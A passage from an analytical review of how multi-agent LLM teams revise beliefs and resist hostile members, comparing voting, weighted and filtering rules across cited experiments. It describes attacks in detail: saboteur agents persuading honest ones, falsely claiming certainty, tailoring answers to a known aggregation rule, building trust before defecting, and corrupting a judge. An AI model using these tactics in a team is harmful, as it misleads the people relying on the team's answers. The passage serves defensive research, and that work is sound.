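Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, used a stricter test, measuring how well a model explains the changes from one round to the next. Three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms, each seeing only one neighbour's answer. On the data used for fitting, the DeGroot model explained 12% to 30% of the variation in these changes, depending on the language model, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model explained 30% to 37%. On new runs, neither explained more than 13%.

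Pokharel and Dantu also found that an agent's probability for the correct answer sometimes rose above the highest value any agent had held at the start, which averaging can't produce. They propose that each agent is also drawn towards a hidden internal belief, which can lie outside the range of the stated ones. Adding this belief to the averaging model raised the explained variation on new runs from about 5% to 44% for Llama-3.1-70B. It didn't improve the average fit for Qwen3-32B and made it much worse for gpt-oss-20b, whose discussions looked more like ordinary averaging.

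In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* by Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), agents' opinions converged at an exponential rate, as the DeGroot model predicts, but towards a different point than it predicts. The final opinion depended strongly on the subject and on the language models' own biases, and hardly at all on the agents' initial opinions. If the same held in a team with an expert, every member's initial view, including the expert's, would have little effect, and the team would drift towards its models' existing biases.

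Averaging is therefore a reasonable first description of how some teams revise their beliefs, especially when one member holds firm. It is too simple for other teams, because a member's influence can change from one question to the next and members can move outside the range of stated views.

### The comparison with human teams

Pappu and colleagues contrast their LLM teams with human teams, which they report reliably match their expert's performance once they are told who the expert is. They cite *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* by Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002), among other studies. They also report that when nobody identifies the expert, human teams usually outperform their average member but not their expert. But Pappu and colleagues did not run human teams under their own protocol, so the contrast depends on comparing different experiments.

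Human groups can sometimes identify their expert without being told. In *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving* (Bonner, 2000), groups of three had to work out which number each letter in a code stood for. The groups were good at judging which member was best, and telling them how each member had scored alone did not improve their judgement. They performed as well as the best of three people working separately.

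However, these groups blended their members' views rather than simply deferring to the best member, who had twice the influence of the others. If that means twice the influence of each, the best member had half the total and the other two had a quarter each, whereas equal averaging would have given each a third. The groups still matched a strong individual, which agrees with the earlier result that unequal weights can preserve an expert's advantage without ignoring everyone else.

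Larger groups did not suffer from dilution in this kind of problem either. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, groups of three, four and five people needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and the three sizes did equally well. However, the experimenter told the group whether each hypothesis was correct, so a member with a good idea could prove it to the others. An LLM expert on the Moon task can explain why a heater is little use, but nobody in the conversation can confirm the official ranking.

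People also have trouble recognising expertise without such proof. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) notes that organisations arguably face few questions on which experts can demonstrate the truth, and that people often mistake confidence or talkativeness for expertise. This mistake looks similar to the preference for confident members that Bause and colleagues found in LLM teams. *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (Baumann and Bonner, 2013) reports that human groups whose members all know who is good at what discuss information more thoroughly, weight it more appropriately and generally perform better than groups whose members lack this knowledge.

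The human results are the clearest reason to think that LLM teams could avoid their losses on ranking tasks, but a fair test would give people and models the same 15 items, named expert and four rounds. It would also record each member's ranking after every round, to show how far the non-experts moved and whether the expert moved toward them.

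## Hostile members who persuade, coordinate or know the rule

The saboteur in Pappu and colleagues' experiments was much weaker than the worst-case attacker that breakdown points assume. A stronger attacker might persuade other members before the vote, exploit mistakes that several members share, or tailor its answer to the aggregation rule.

### Persuasion before the vote

If the hostile member in a team of four convinces one honest member, the vote may end in a tie, and if it convinces two, the wrong answer wins. Persuasion increases the number of corrupted reports without changing the rule's breakdown point.

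Suppose the three honest members all start with the right answer, and the saboteur has a 20% chance of convincing each one, independently of the others. The vote is then right 70% of the time, with ties broken at random. If members are still convinced independently, the vote is right 90% of the time with six honest members and 99% with fourteen. But if the members are copies of one model, an argument may convince either all of them or none, and adding members then doesn't help. With a 20% chance of convincing them all and an 80% chance of convincing none, the team is right 80% of the time, whatever its size.

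In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, an early test of persuasion, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) made one of three debaters an adversary. They gave it a wrong answer to defend through three rounds and reminded it after each round not to change its mind. The first-round vote already included the adversary's wrong answer, so any later fall in accuracy came from the other two members changing their answers.

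| Model | Change in the team's accuracy | Change in the share of honest members who agree with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −30 to −20 | +28 to +40 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25 to −12 | +33 to +43 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23 to −9 | +18 to +30 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −17 to −9 | +10 to +23 |
| GPT-4o | −6 to +9 | −10 to −5 |

(Percentage points from the first round to the last; ranges cover four question sets on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.)

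Teams built on four of the five models lost accuracy on every question set. In the GPT-4o team, honest members moved away from the adversary, and accuracy rose on two of the four sets. Because every member of a team used the same model, it is unclear whether GPT-4o was harder to convince or worse at convincing others. When the GPT-4o adversary had stronger arguments for the wrong answer, accuracy on the misconception questions fell by 5 points, where it had previously risen by about 3.

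Some of these changes might also have happened in an honest debate, but that is unlikely to explain why agreement with one chosen wrong answer grew so much. Amayuelas and colleagues also found that adding agents or rounds made little difference. This is closer to what we would expect if copies of a model were either all persuaded or all unpersuaded than if the saboteur had to convince each member separately.

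A newer experiment separates the effect of a wrong answer in the vote from the effect of discussing it. In *The Consensus Trap*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) added a private note asserting the same wrong answer to the prompts of some of the five agents in a team. These agents were misled rather than hostile, since nobody told them to persuade anyone. The team either voted without any contact, or each agent read all five initial answers and revised its own before the vote.

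With one misled agent, accuracy averaged 90.8% for the plain vote and 87.8% after debate, over five models and six reasoning benchmarks. With two misled agents, it averaged 86.1% for the vote and 78.6% after debate. Nearly all of the difference between voting and debate came from one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. With two misled agents, its accuracy fell from 83.3% under voting to 45.3% after debate, while the other four models averaged 86.8% under voting and 86.9% after debate. The study did not test debate among five agents without misleading notes, so Qwen2.5-Coder's drop may reflect poor debating in general rather than debate spreading the error.

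### Copies that fail together

A hostile member needs fewer allies if the honest members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* members has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the members' average is then

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

Independent members would achieve the same variance with a team of size

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

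This is the effective team size, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys that sample people in clusters. Eight members with ρ = 0.5 count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8 independent members. A thousand would count as just under two, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

The accuracy of voting has a similar limit. Suppose each member is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. On half of the questions all the members give the same answer, and on the other half they err independently, which makes ρ equal to 0.5. The majority vote of a very large team is right on almost all of the questions where members err independently but on only 70% of the others, so its accuracy cannot rise above 85%. If the members erred independently on every question, it would approach 100%.

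Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much copies of a language model overlap. Their main tests used teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which answered alone and then revised their answers twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, agreement was already 0.97 before discussion, on a scale where 1 means all copies always agree. On mathematical word problems, it rose from 0.51 before discussion to 0.78 after.

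They also calculated an effective number of answers, which is two for a team split evenly between two answers. In teams where every agent read every other agent's answer, this number levelled off at about 1.2 on the multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on the word problems. When 30 agents revised their answers to the word problems without seeing anyone else's, the number reached about six.

A low number can also mean that all the members are correct, since they then give the same answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured whether members tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. By that measure, the effective team size levelled off on the word problems even without discussion. Much of the extra variety was in wrong answers, so it added little independent evidence about the right one.

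Designers can estimate the ceiling from tests on small teams. The model in the study assumes that the correlation in a team of *N* is *cN*<sup>−β</sup>. If β is zero, the correlation stays the same as the team grows, and the effective size cannot exceed 1/*c*. With *c* and β fitted to teams of two to five, the model predicted results for teams of up to 30 with a mean error of at most 12%.

Copies of one model can act like a coalition without coordinating. Because they learned from the same data, they tend to share misconceptions and respond alike to a misleading sentence. If three copies in a team of five make the same mistake, they outvote the other two, as three conspirators would. A Byzantine protocol that can handle one faulty member in five does not protect against this, even though none of them is lying. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested changes to how the agents communicated, but only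 mixing different models raised the ceiling.

### When most members are misled

Adding voters makes a majority vote more reliable only if the right answer is the most common one. Liu and colleagues gave three out of every five copies of Llama-4-Scout a strongly worded order to choose a particular wrong answer. A single answer picked at random was right 46% of the time, but a vote over 40 answers was right only 27%.

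The usual argument for voting works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each vote is independent and has a 40% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 41 only about 10% of the time. The fall from 46% to 27% is an average over six benchmarks. On one, which involves tracking shuffled objects, accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, and most of the misled agents gave the correct answer despite their orders.

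Liu and colleagues prove that no rule can solve this problem if it uses only the final answers and treats all members and all answers alike. As in the earlier problem, the same list of answers has two possible explanations. Three votes for B and two for C look the same whether the minority or the majority is misled, so a rule that is usually right when the minority is misled must usually be wrong when the majority is.

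Their alternative lets agents influence the reasoning before the team votes. The agents take turns writing a shared solution, each adding at most 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) per turn. If one agent corrects an equation, the next must continue from text that includes the correction. The team produces five solutions this way and votes on their answers.

| Misled members out of five | Mild note: vote alone | Mild note: debate, then vote | Mild note: turn-taking, then vote | Strong order: vote alone | Strong order: turn-taking, then vote |
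|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 75.3 |
| 3 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 74.2 | 13.0 | 42.3 |
| 4 | 35.2 | 41.7 | 57.4 | 8.0 | 16.7 |

(Accuracy in per cent, averaged over five models and six benchmarks.)

With the mild note, turn-taking was almost as accurate as a plain vote when a minority of agents were misled, and much more accurate when a majority were. With the strong order, turn-taking still beat the vote when three agents were misled, but it was wrong more often than right. When two were misled, it was about 11 points less accurate than the vote. A likely reason is that a misled agent spoils only its own answer when it votes alone, but writes part of all five answers under turn-taking.

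Turn-taking also failed when four of the five agents had strong orders. Even with Llama-4-Scout, one of the models that turn-taking helped most, accuracy fell from about 40% for a single shared solution to 34% for a vote over 40 solutions, because most of the solutions were wrong.

In a separate test on 32 mathematics questions with three misled agents, Liu and colleagues measured how each contribution changed a model's preference for the right answer over the planted one. Over a full round, the two honest agents together raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.70 on average, and the three misled agents together lowered them by 0.14, so the odds rose by a factor of about 1.8. Individual rounds varied widely, and only 57% moved towards the right answer.

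What members write can therefore matter more than how many there are. In one team, three copies of a large Llama model were misled and two copies of a much smaller one were not. The team was right 18% of the time with voting and 86% with turn-taking. But every benchmark in the study has answers that members can check by reasoning, unlike the Moon ranking. The misled agents also had fixed instructions. The study did not test a saboteur that tried to undo each correction, which might do more harm.

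### Choosing among written answers

Medians and trimmed means work only on numbers, and voting requires answers that match exactly, so none of them works for five paragraphs of legal advice. A rule for text can score each answer on its merits or select answers that resemble one another.

DecentLLMs, which Jo and Park (2025) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, takes the first approach. It divides the agents into workers, which write answers independently, and evaluators, which score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. Each answer's final score is the geometric median of the evaluators' scores, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With only one criterion, this would be the ordinary median. The answer with the highest total wins.

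On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, the rule was right 71% of the time, compared with 64% for a system that needs two thirds of the agents to approve a leader's proposal and 50% for one that needs a simple majority. Instead of running these two votes, Jo and Park assumed that the leader would propose the answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list, so the comparison is weak evidence of how real votes would have gone.

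They also tested the rule on one question with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of hostile ones, who gave a hostile worker full marks and everyone else zero. The rule chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators. With seven, it chose the hostile worker's answer, although most evaluators were still honest. The geometric median limits how far bad scores can pull the result, but like the ordinary median it can be badly biased before it breaks down. This bias is worse when honest evaluators disagree widely.

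SecMAS takes the second approach. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, consider a manager agent that hands each part of a task to a group of agents, who answer independently. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can calculate how similar two answers are. If the group has *m* members and at most *f* are hostile, the rule works as follows:

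1. For each answer, it finds the *m* − *f* − 2 other answers most similar to it.
2. It adds up those similarities to give the answer a score.
3. It selects the answer with the highest score.

In a group of ten that guards against two hostile members, each answer's score depends on the six answers closest to it. This is essentially the Krum rule from federated learning, applied to meanings instead of model updates.

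### What SecMAS guarantees

The guarantee rests on two assumptions. Hostile members must be a minority, with *m* greater than 2*f* + 1. Honest answers must also be close to the truth. More precisely, similarity runs from −1 to 1, and each honest answer must have a similarity to the correct one above 1 − ε with probability greater than 1 − exp(−ε²/2σ²), where σ describes how much honest answers vary. The similarity between the selected answer and the correct one then exceeds 1 − *C*²ε with probability greater than 1 − *m* exp(−ε²/2σ²), where

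*C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1))

For ten members and *f* = 2, *C*² is about 10.2. If every honest answer has a similarity of at least 0.95 to the truth, the selected answer is guaranteed a similarity of only about 0.49. With *f* = 4, *C*² rises to 25 and the guaranteed similarity falls to −0.25.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the teams' final answers had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the reference answers. If the individual answers were no closer than that, the bound for *f* = 2 would fall below −1 and guarantee nothing. The case for SecMAS therefore rests mainly on its experimental results.

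### Attackers who know the rule

Wang and colleagues built teams for 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. In each test, two of the ten agents in one group were hostile and could coordinate. A program tailored their answers to whatever the attacker knew about the team. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the team's final answer departed from the reference answer.

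An attacker who knew nothing about the team succeeded against DecentLLMs on 50% of tasks. Knowing which language model the manager used barely helped (51%), but also knowing the aggregation rule raised success to 87%, and seeing the honest agents' answers as well raised it to 92%. DecentLLMs had coped in its own tests, where the hostile workers only inserted advertisements and altered numbers at random. Those tests gave little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who tailors answers to the evaluators.

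Other rules failed too, including one that asks a language model to summarise all the answers and one that picks the agent claiming the most confidence. Attacks on SecMAS succeeded on no more than 2% of tasks in any field, even when the attacker knew the rule, the model and the honest answers. SecMAS also resisted attacks when three of ten agents were hostile.

The designer must still set *f* high enough. When Wang and colleagues set *f* to 1 but two agents were hostile, attacks began to succeed. Setting *f* as high as 4 hardly changed answer quality when there was no attack, so they recommend guarding against nearly half the group. They also found that teams drawing on more language models were harder to attack, whichever rule the teams used.

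In both SecMAS and DecentLLMs, the agents who write the answers work separately. If they talked first, a persuasive saboteur could win over enough honest agents to leave the rest in the minority before either rule was applied.

### What happens to a lone correct answer

SecMAS ignores how convincing an answer is, so it resists well-written falsehoods but cannot recognise a convincing truth. Suppose all ten members of a team are honest, but nine make the same mistake and only the tenth, an expert, answers correctly. The wrong answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.6 to the correct one. With *f* = 2, each wrong answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and the correct one scores 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, so the rule discards the expert's answer.

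In a team of four that guards against one hostile member, *m* − *f* − 2 is one, so the two most similar answers always win. An expert whose answer differs from those of three like-minded colleagues cannot win. Measuring distance by meaning therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem of the expert who looks like an outlier.

Wang and colleagues did not measure this loss. They report that SecMAS was as good as the other rules when there was no attack, but its final answers then agreed with the reference on all 500 tasks, so the tasks can rarely have required the team to follow a lone expert. One of the six language models behind the agents had also written the tasks and their reference answers, which may have made honest agents unusually likely to agree with the reference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may fail when honest answers vary greatly in quality.

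DecentLLMs could in principle keep a lone correct answer, because its scores don't depend on how many others agree. But the evaluators have to recognise that the answer is right. In Jo and Park's detailed example, the winning answer was correct, but a wrong answer scored 83.0 while two other correct ones scored 80.4 and 55.6. Without the winning answer, the ranking could easily have been unreliable. Openness to a good argument, which could save a lone correct answer, also let the tailored falsehoods through.

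A direct comparison would use questions that only one of ten honest agents answers correctly, and record how often each rule keeps the correct answer with and without hostile members. Neither study includes such a test, so they don't show how much expertise SecMAS gives up for its near-perfect security.

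## Giving better members more weight, and who decides the weights

Majority voting and SecMAS's comparison of answers both give every member the same weight, so a lone expert loses if the other members share a mistake. A team that knows which members are more reliable can give them more weight. For numerical estimates, the best weights are the inverse variances described earlier. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives the best weights for votes. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) examines what changes when members' errors are related.

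### The best weights for a vote

On a yes-or-no question, suppose member *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, members err independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The team has the best chance of being right if it gives each member the weight

*w*ᵢ = log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ))

and chooses the answer with the larger total weight.

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. A member that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to vote yes when yes is correct as when no is correct, so its yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by nine. A yes vote from a member that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Each independent vote multiplies the odds, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. A member that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its yes vote counts as evidence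 for no.

If a team of five has one expert who is right 90% of the time and four members who are each right 60% of the time, then with natural logarithms the expert's weight is 2.20 and each of the others' is 0.41. Even if all four oppose the expert, their combined weight is only 1.62, so the best rule is always to follow the expert, and the team is right 90% of the time.

A simple majority does much worse. When the expert is right, at least two of the other four must also be right, which happens 82.1% of the time. When the expert is wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens 47.5% of the time. The majority is therefore right 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 78.6% of the time.

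In the earlier numerical example, the weaker members improved the estimate even though the expert had most of the weight. In this vote, their weight is too small to ever change the result. They can change it if a second expert joins. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one expert gives 90.0% accuracy, a simple majority 87.7%, and the weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two experts when they agree and lets the other three decide when they disagree.

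A small change in one member's accuracy can completely change the best decision rule. In a group of three with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best member should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes best and is right 71.9% of the time. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, which appeared the same year, covers both rules and the weighted votes between them with one theorem.

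The expert has less power when a question has more than two possible answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) extends the formula to votes among language models. If there are *m* options and a member who errs is equally likely to choose any wrong one, the weight becomes log((*m* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). With four options, the expert has a weight of 3.30 and the others have 1.50 each, so three of them can overrule the expert if they agree on a different answer. The formula treats their agreement as strong evidence because independent members seldom choose the same wrong option. Copies of one model often do, so the formula would give their agreement too much weight.

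### When the expert may be hostile

If the member that everyone takes for the expert is a saboteur that always votes for the wrong answer, a team of five that follows it is never right. A simple majority vote is still right whenever at least three of the other four members are right, which happens 47.5% of the time.

Let *h* be the probability that the supposed expert is hostile. Deferring to the expert gives the right answer with probability 0.9(1 − *h*), and a simple majority does so with probability 0.786(1 − *h*) + 0.475*h*. Deferring is therefore better only if *h* is below about 0.19.

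The team's third option is to lower the expert's weight to account for the risk that it is hostile. If that risk is *h*, the chance that the expert's vote is right falls to 0.9(1 − *h*). Once *h* exceeds about 7%, the expert's best weight is less than the other four members' combined weight of 1.62, so they should overrule the expert if they all disagree with it.

| Rule | Accuracy if the expert is honest | Accuracy if the expert is hostile | Chance of hostility at which this rule is best |
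|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the expert | 90.0% | 0% | Below 7% |
| Follow the expert unless all four others disagree | 89.0% | 13.0% | 7% to 23% |
| Simple majority | 78.6% | 47.5% | 23% to 44% |

The middle rule loses one percentage point of accuracy when the expert is honest and gains 13 when the expert is hostile. At the break-even point, a 19% chance that the expert is hostile, the middle rule is right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for the other two. If that chance is above 44%, the expert's vote is more likely to be wrong than right, so it should have a negative weight.

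If one member holds more than half the total weight, as the expert in this team does with 58%, corrupting that member is enough to control the result. A simple majority of five, by contrast, can outvote any two saboteurs. Outweighing the expert would take six members with 60% accuracy, all voting the same way. An attacker who can choose which member to corrupt will therefore choose the expert. Researchers saw this risk long before language models existed. *Potential variability of decisional skills in uncertain dichotomous choice situations* (1984) compares following the expert with a simple majority when members' skills may vary, and its keywords include "decisional sabotage".

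Shapley and Grofman suggest treating members whose votes are related as a bloc and giving the bloc a single weight based on its accuracy. If the four weaker members are copies of one model and always vote alike, together they get the weight of one member, 0.41. A simple majority always follows them, so it is right 60% of the time whether or not the expert is hostile. Deferring to the expert is now better as long as the chance of hostility is below one third. This threshold is higher than before because the four copies together are no more accurate than one.

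Shapley and Grofman also describe a group of three in which one member is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. The other two are each right with probability *r*. A majority vote is right only if both of them are, which has probability *r*². A unanimous vote must be wrong, because it includes the member who is always wrong. If the group follows the majority when the vote is split but reverses unanimous votes, its accuracy is *r*² + (1 − *r*)². With *r* = 0.8, this raises accuracy from 64% to 68%, which no set of weights can achieve.

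That rule works only against a saboteur who doesn't know about it. A saboteur who knew the rule and saw the other two members' votes could vote with them whenever both were right, and the group would reverse the correct unanimous answer. If the saboteur also voted so that every wrong majority was two to one rather than unanimous, the group would never be right.

### Four sources of weights

So far, the calculations have assumed that someone knows how accurate each member is. In practice, designers have tried four ways to find out.

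| Source of weights | What it requires | How a hostile member can gain weight |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own confidence | Members who know when they are likely to be wrong | Claim to be certain |
| Track record | Past questions with known answers | Answer honestly until the team trusts it |
| Outside judge | A judge who can assess the work | Deceive or corrupt the judge |
| Each receiver's own check | Members who can assess one another's work | Write a wrong answer that looks right to the receivers |

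### Confidence and the 85.7% claim

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed a confidence-based protocol called CP-WBFT. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The team chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break ties. One agent with a confidence of 1.0 can therefore override six agents with 0.95.

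In a second version, a program called a probe estimates each agent's confidence from the model's internal activity while it answers. Zheng and colleagues trained the probe on examples of correct and incorrect answers.

They report that the protocol works even when six out of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. With the probe and all agents connected, average accuracy rose from 14.3%, with only one agent right, to 100%, both on mathematical word problems and on a test of whether models respond appropriately to questions that sound dangerous. Stated confidence worked less well, raising accuracy from 70% to 90% on the word problems but only from 26% to 30% on the safety questions. When all messages had to pass through one faulty agent, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 17% to 4%.

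However, the "Byzantine" agents in these tests were just weaker models. In the tests of stated confidence, for example, they were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo and the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini. The weaker models tried to answer correctly and did not falsify their confidence. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, which they chose because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly. The experiment therefore shows that one capable member can lead six weaker ones if its confidence reflects its accuracy.

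That result concerns expertise and does not overturn the classical limit of fewer than one third faulty members, which assumes those members can send any message, including a false claim of certainty. The probe should be harder to manipulate than stated confidence because an agent can't raise its score just by typing a higher number. But the probe needs access to the model's internals, and the tests don't show whether it would detect a model that represents the right answer internally but deliberately gives a wrong one.

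Weighting votes by members' stated confidence may add little, even when the members are honest. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) ran 4,500 trials in which councils of three different language models discussed whether claims were true. On average, the members stated a confidence of about 83% but were right only 73% of the time. Weighting their votes by confidence gave an accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 73.4% for a simple majority.

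### Weights from a track record

The method that Stan and Napoletano propose records only which answers each member proposed, challenged or conceded. It ignores stated confidence and the wording of arguments. It uses about 25 questions with known answers to estimate how often each member's moves point to the correct answer, then weights the members on new questions accordingly. When each member casts one vote, this gives the log-odds rule.

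A more detailed version estimates which answers each member tends to give for each correct answer. With three options, for instance, it can show that a member usually says "no" when the correct answer is "maybe".

To test these methods, Stan and Napoletano told one or two of the three members to argue for wrong answers and hide their aim. The same members were hostile on every question, including the questions used to set the weights.

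| Hostile members out of three | Simple majority | Majority without members that did no better than chance | Track-record weights | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 57.3 | 75.1 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 66.1 | 73.4 | 89.2 |

(Accuracy in per cent on the true-or-false claims.)

The detailed version was more accurate with two hostile members than with none. On a yes-or-no question, a member who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right. The hostile members' moves pointed to the truth only about 18% to 24% of the time. A member who is right 20% of the time gets a log-odds weight of −1.39, the same size as the weight for 80% accuracy but with the opposite sign, so removing that member loses information.

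But weights could not undo all the effects of persuasion. With two hostile members, the simpler version was right 93.3% of the time when it used only the answers members gave before discussion, about 20 points more than when it used the full discussion. The hostile members had changed the honest member's mind in some later rounds, which made that member's track record less useful.

The program needs questions with known answers, because without them it can learn only who tends to agree with whom. When Stan and Napoletano left them out in a test with two hostile members, the program favored the hostile pair and was right only 17.8% of the time. Like the single list discussed earlier, a record of agreement over many questions has two possible explanations. Two members who agree against a third may be two honest members facing a saboteur or two saboteurs facing an honest member.

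As in federated learning, a track record helps little if a member turns hostile after earning trust or if different members take turns being hostile. Members who are right about half the time are also hard to use, because their votes are almost no evidence for or against an answer.

A saboteur could also exploit negative weights by giving correct answers once the team has learned to reverse what the saboteur says. Stan and Napoletano found that the detailed version lost its entire advantage when hostile members changed their pattern of errors after the designer had set the weights. They recommend updating the weights regularly, but leave open how to defend against attackers who know the rule.

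### An outside judge

A team without a stock of answered questions can ask another model to grade its work. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score that changes after every question. A judge rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The update is

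new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × rating)

where η controls how quickly scores change. With η = 0.5, an agent that has a score of 0.5 and contributed 40% of a completely wrong answer falls to 0.4. An agent that contributed nothing keeps its score.

This method can cope with a hostile majority because agents don't vote on one another's credibility. In tests with five small models, a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, acted as the judge. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed at about 31% whether one or four agents were hostile, while teams without credibility scores never exceeded 24%. On mathematical word problems, though, majority voting did better than using the scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to mistakes by the judge, which had difficulty identifying each agent's contribution to a long calculation.

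Team accuracy depended heavily on the judge's ability. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the best team's accuracy on word problems fell by 54%. On 50 coding problems, even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, and teams that used its scores solved 12% to 16%, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion.

Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is good enough, giving the question directly to the judge may be better. The judge also sets every member's weight, so an attacker who corrupts the judge can control the team without corrupting any member.

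### Letting each member check the others

Self-Anchored Consensus, which Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, avoids a central judge. Each agent first answers the question and uses its own language model to score that answer from 0 to 1. In each round, it then does the following:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer itself and ignores any confidence the neighbour claims.
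3. Among the answers that score below its own, it drops the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
4. It revises its answer after reading the remaining ones with their scores. It may also keep its old answer.

The method adapts the approximate agreement of Dolev and colleagues, in which each member drops the lowest and highest values. Here each member sorts answers by how good it thinks they are, so an answer unlike all the others can still be kept. A lone expert's answer is kept if the members who receive it recognise its quality.

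*F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent should have to withstand. Lee and colleagues count weak honest members as unreliable, along with hostile ones, since both can send wrong answers. If a reliable agent has at most *F* unreliable neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This holds for the same reason as in approximate agreement. If the agent keeps an unreliable neighbour's answer that scores below its own, it has dropped *F* other answers that scored no higher, and at least one of those came from a reliable neighbour.

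The network must also have enough links for good answers to keep spreading after every agent has dropped *F* neighbours. A fully connected group of seven meets this condition with *F* = 3. But the guarantee applies only to the scores that an agent gives, so it is no more reliable than the agent's judgement.

This checking takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues count 91 language model calls for seven agents over six rounds, compared with seven calls for a plain vote.

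### How well experts keep their accuracy

Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT in teams of four strong models, two weak ones and one hostile agent. The hostile agent repeated poor answers from a weak model and falsely reported a confidence of 1.0. They also tested one team of four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three hostile agents.

| Questions | Hostile agents out of seven | Strong members under CP-WBFT | Strong members under Self-Anchored Consensus |
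|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

(Average accuracy before and after six rounds, with all agents connected. MATH, AIME and HMMT are sets of mathematics problems.)

Under CP-WBFT, a single false claim of certainty made strong models abandon correct answers. With Self-Anchored Consensus, strong models kept most of their accuracy and weak members often improved, from 26% to 34% on MATH and from 67% to 72% on AIME.

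Strong members still ended below their starting accuracy in all four rows. On AIME, in a less densely connected network, they fell from 78% to 68%. In another test, where pairs of small open models worked on 500 mathematics problems, the strong models improved from 68% to 72%. A team's accuracy also need not fall as much as that of its strong members. On AIME with all agents connected, a majority vote after the last round was right 77% of the time, slightly more than the strong members' average before discussion.

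The results were less favourable in the GPT-5.6 Sol test. All four honest agents answered every question correctly before they communicated, and they were a majority of the seven agents, so a plain vote at that point would have been right 100% of the time. After six rounds of filtering and revision, the vote was right 93% of the time. When experts already form a majority, a team has little to gain from having them read wrong answers, even through a good filter.

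These tests used only one kind of hostile agent, and it did not adapt its answers to the receivers. As described in the previous section, tailored falsehoods often deceived the evaluators in DecentLLMs. Self-Anchored Consensus also relies on models to score answers, so a saboteur might write a false solution that scores well with most of the team.

### When a weak member cannot check an expert

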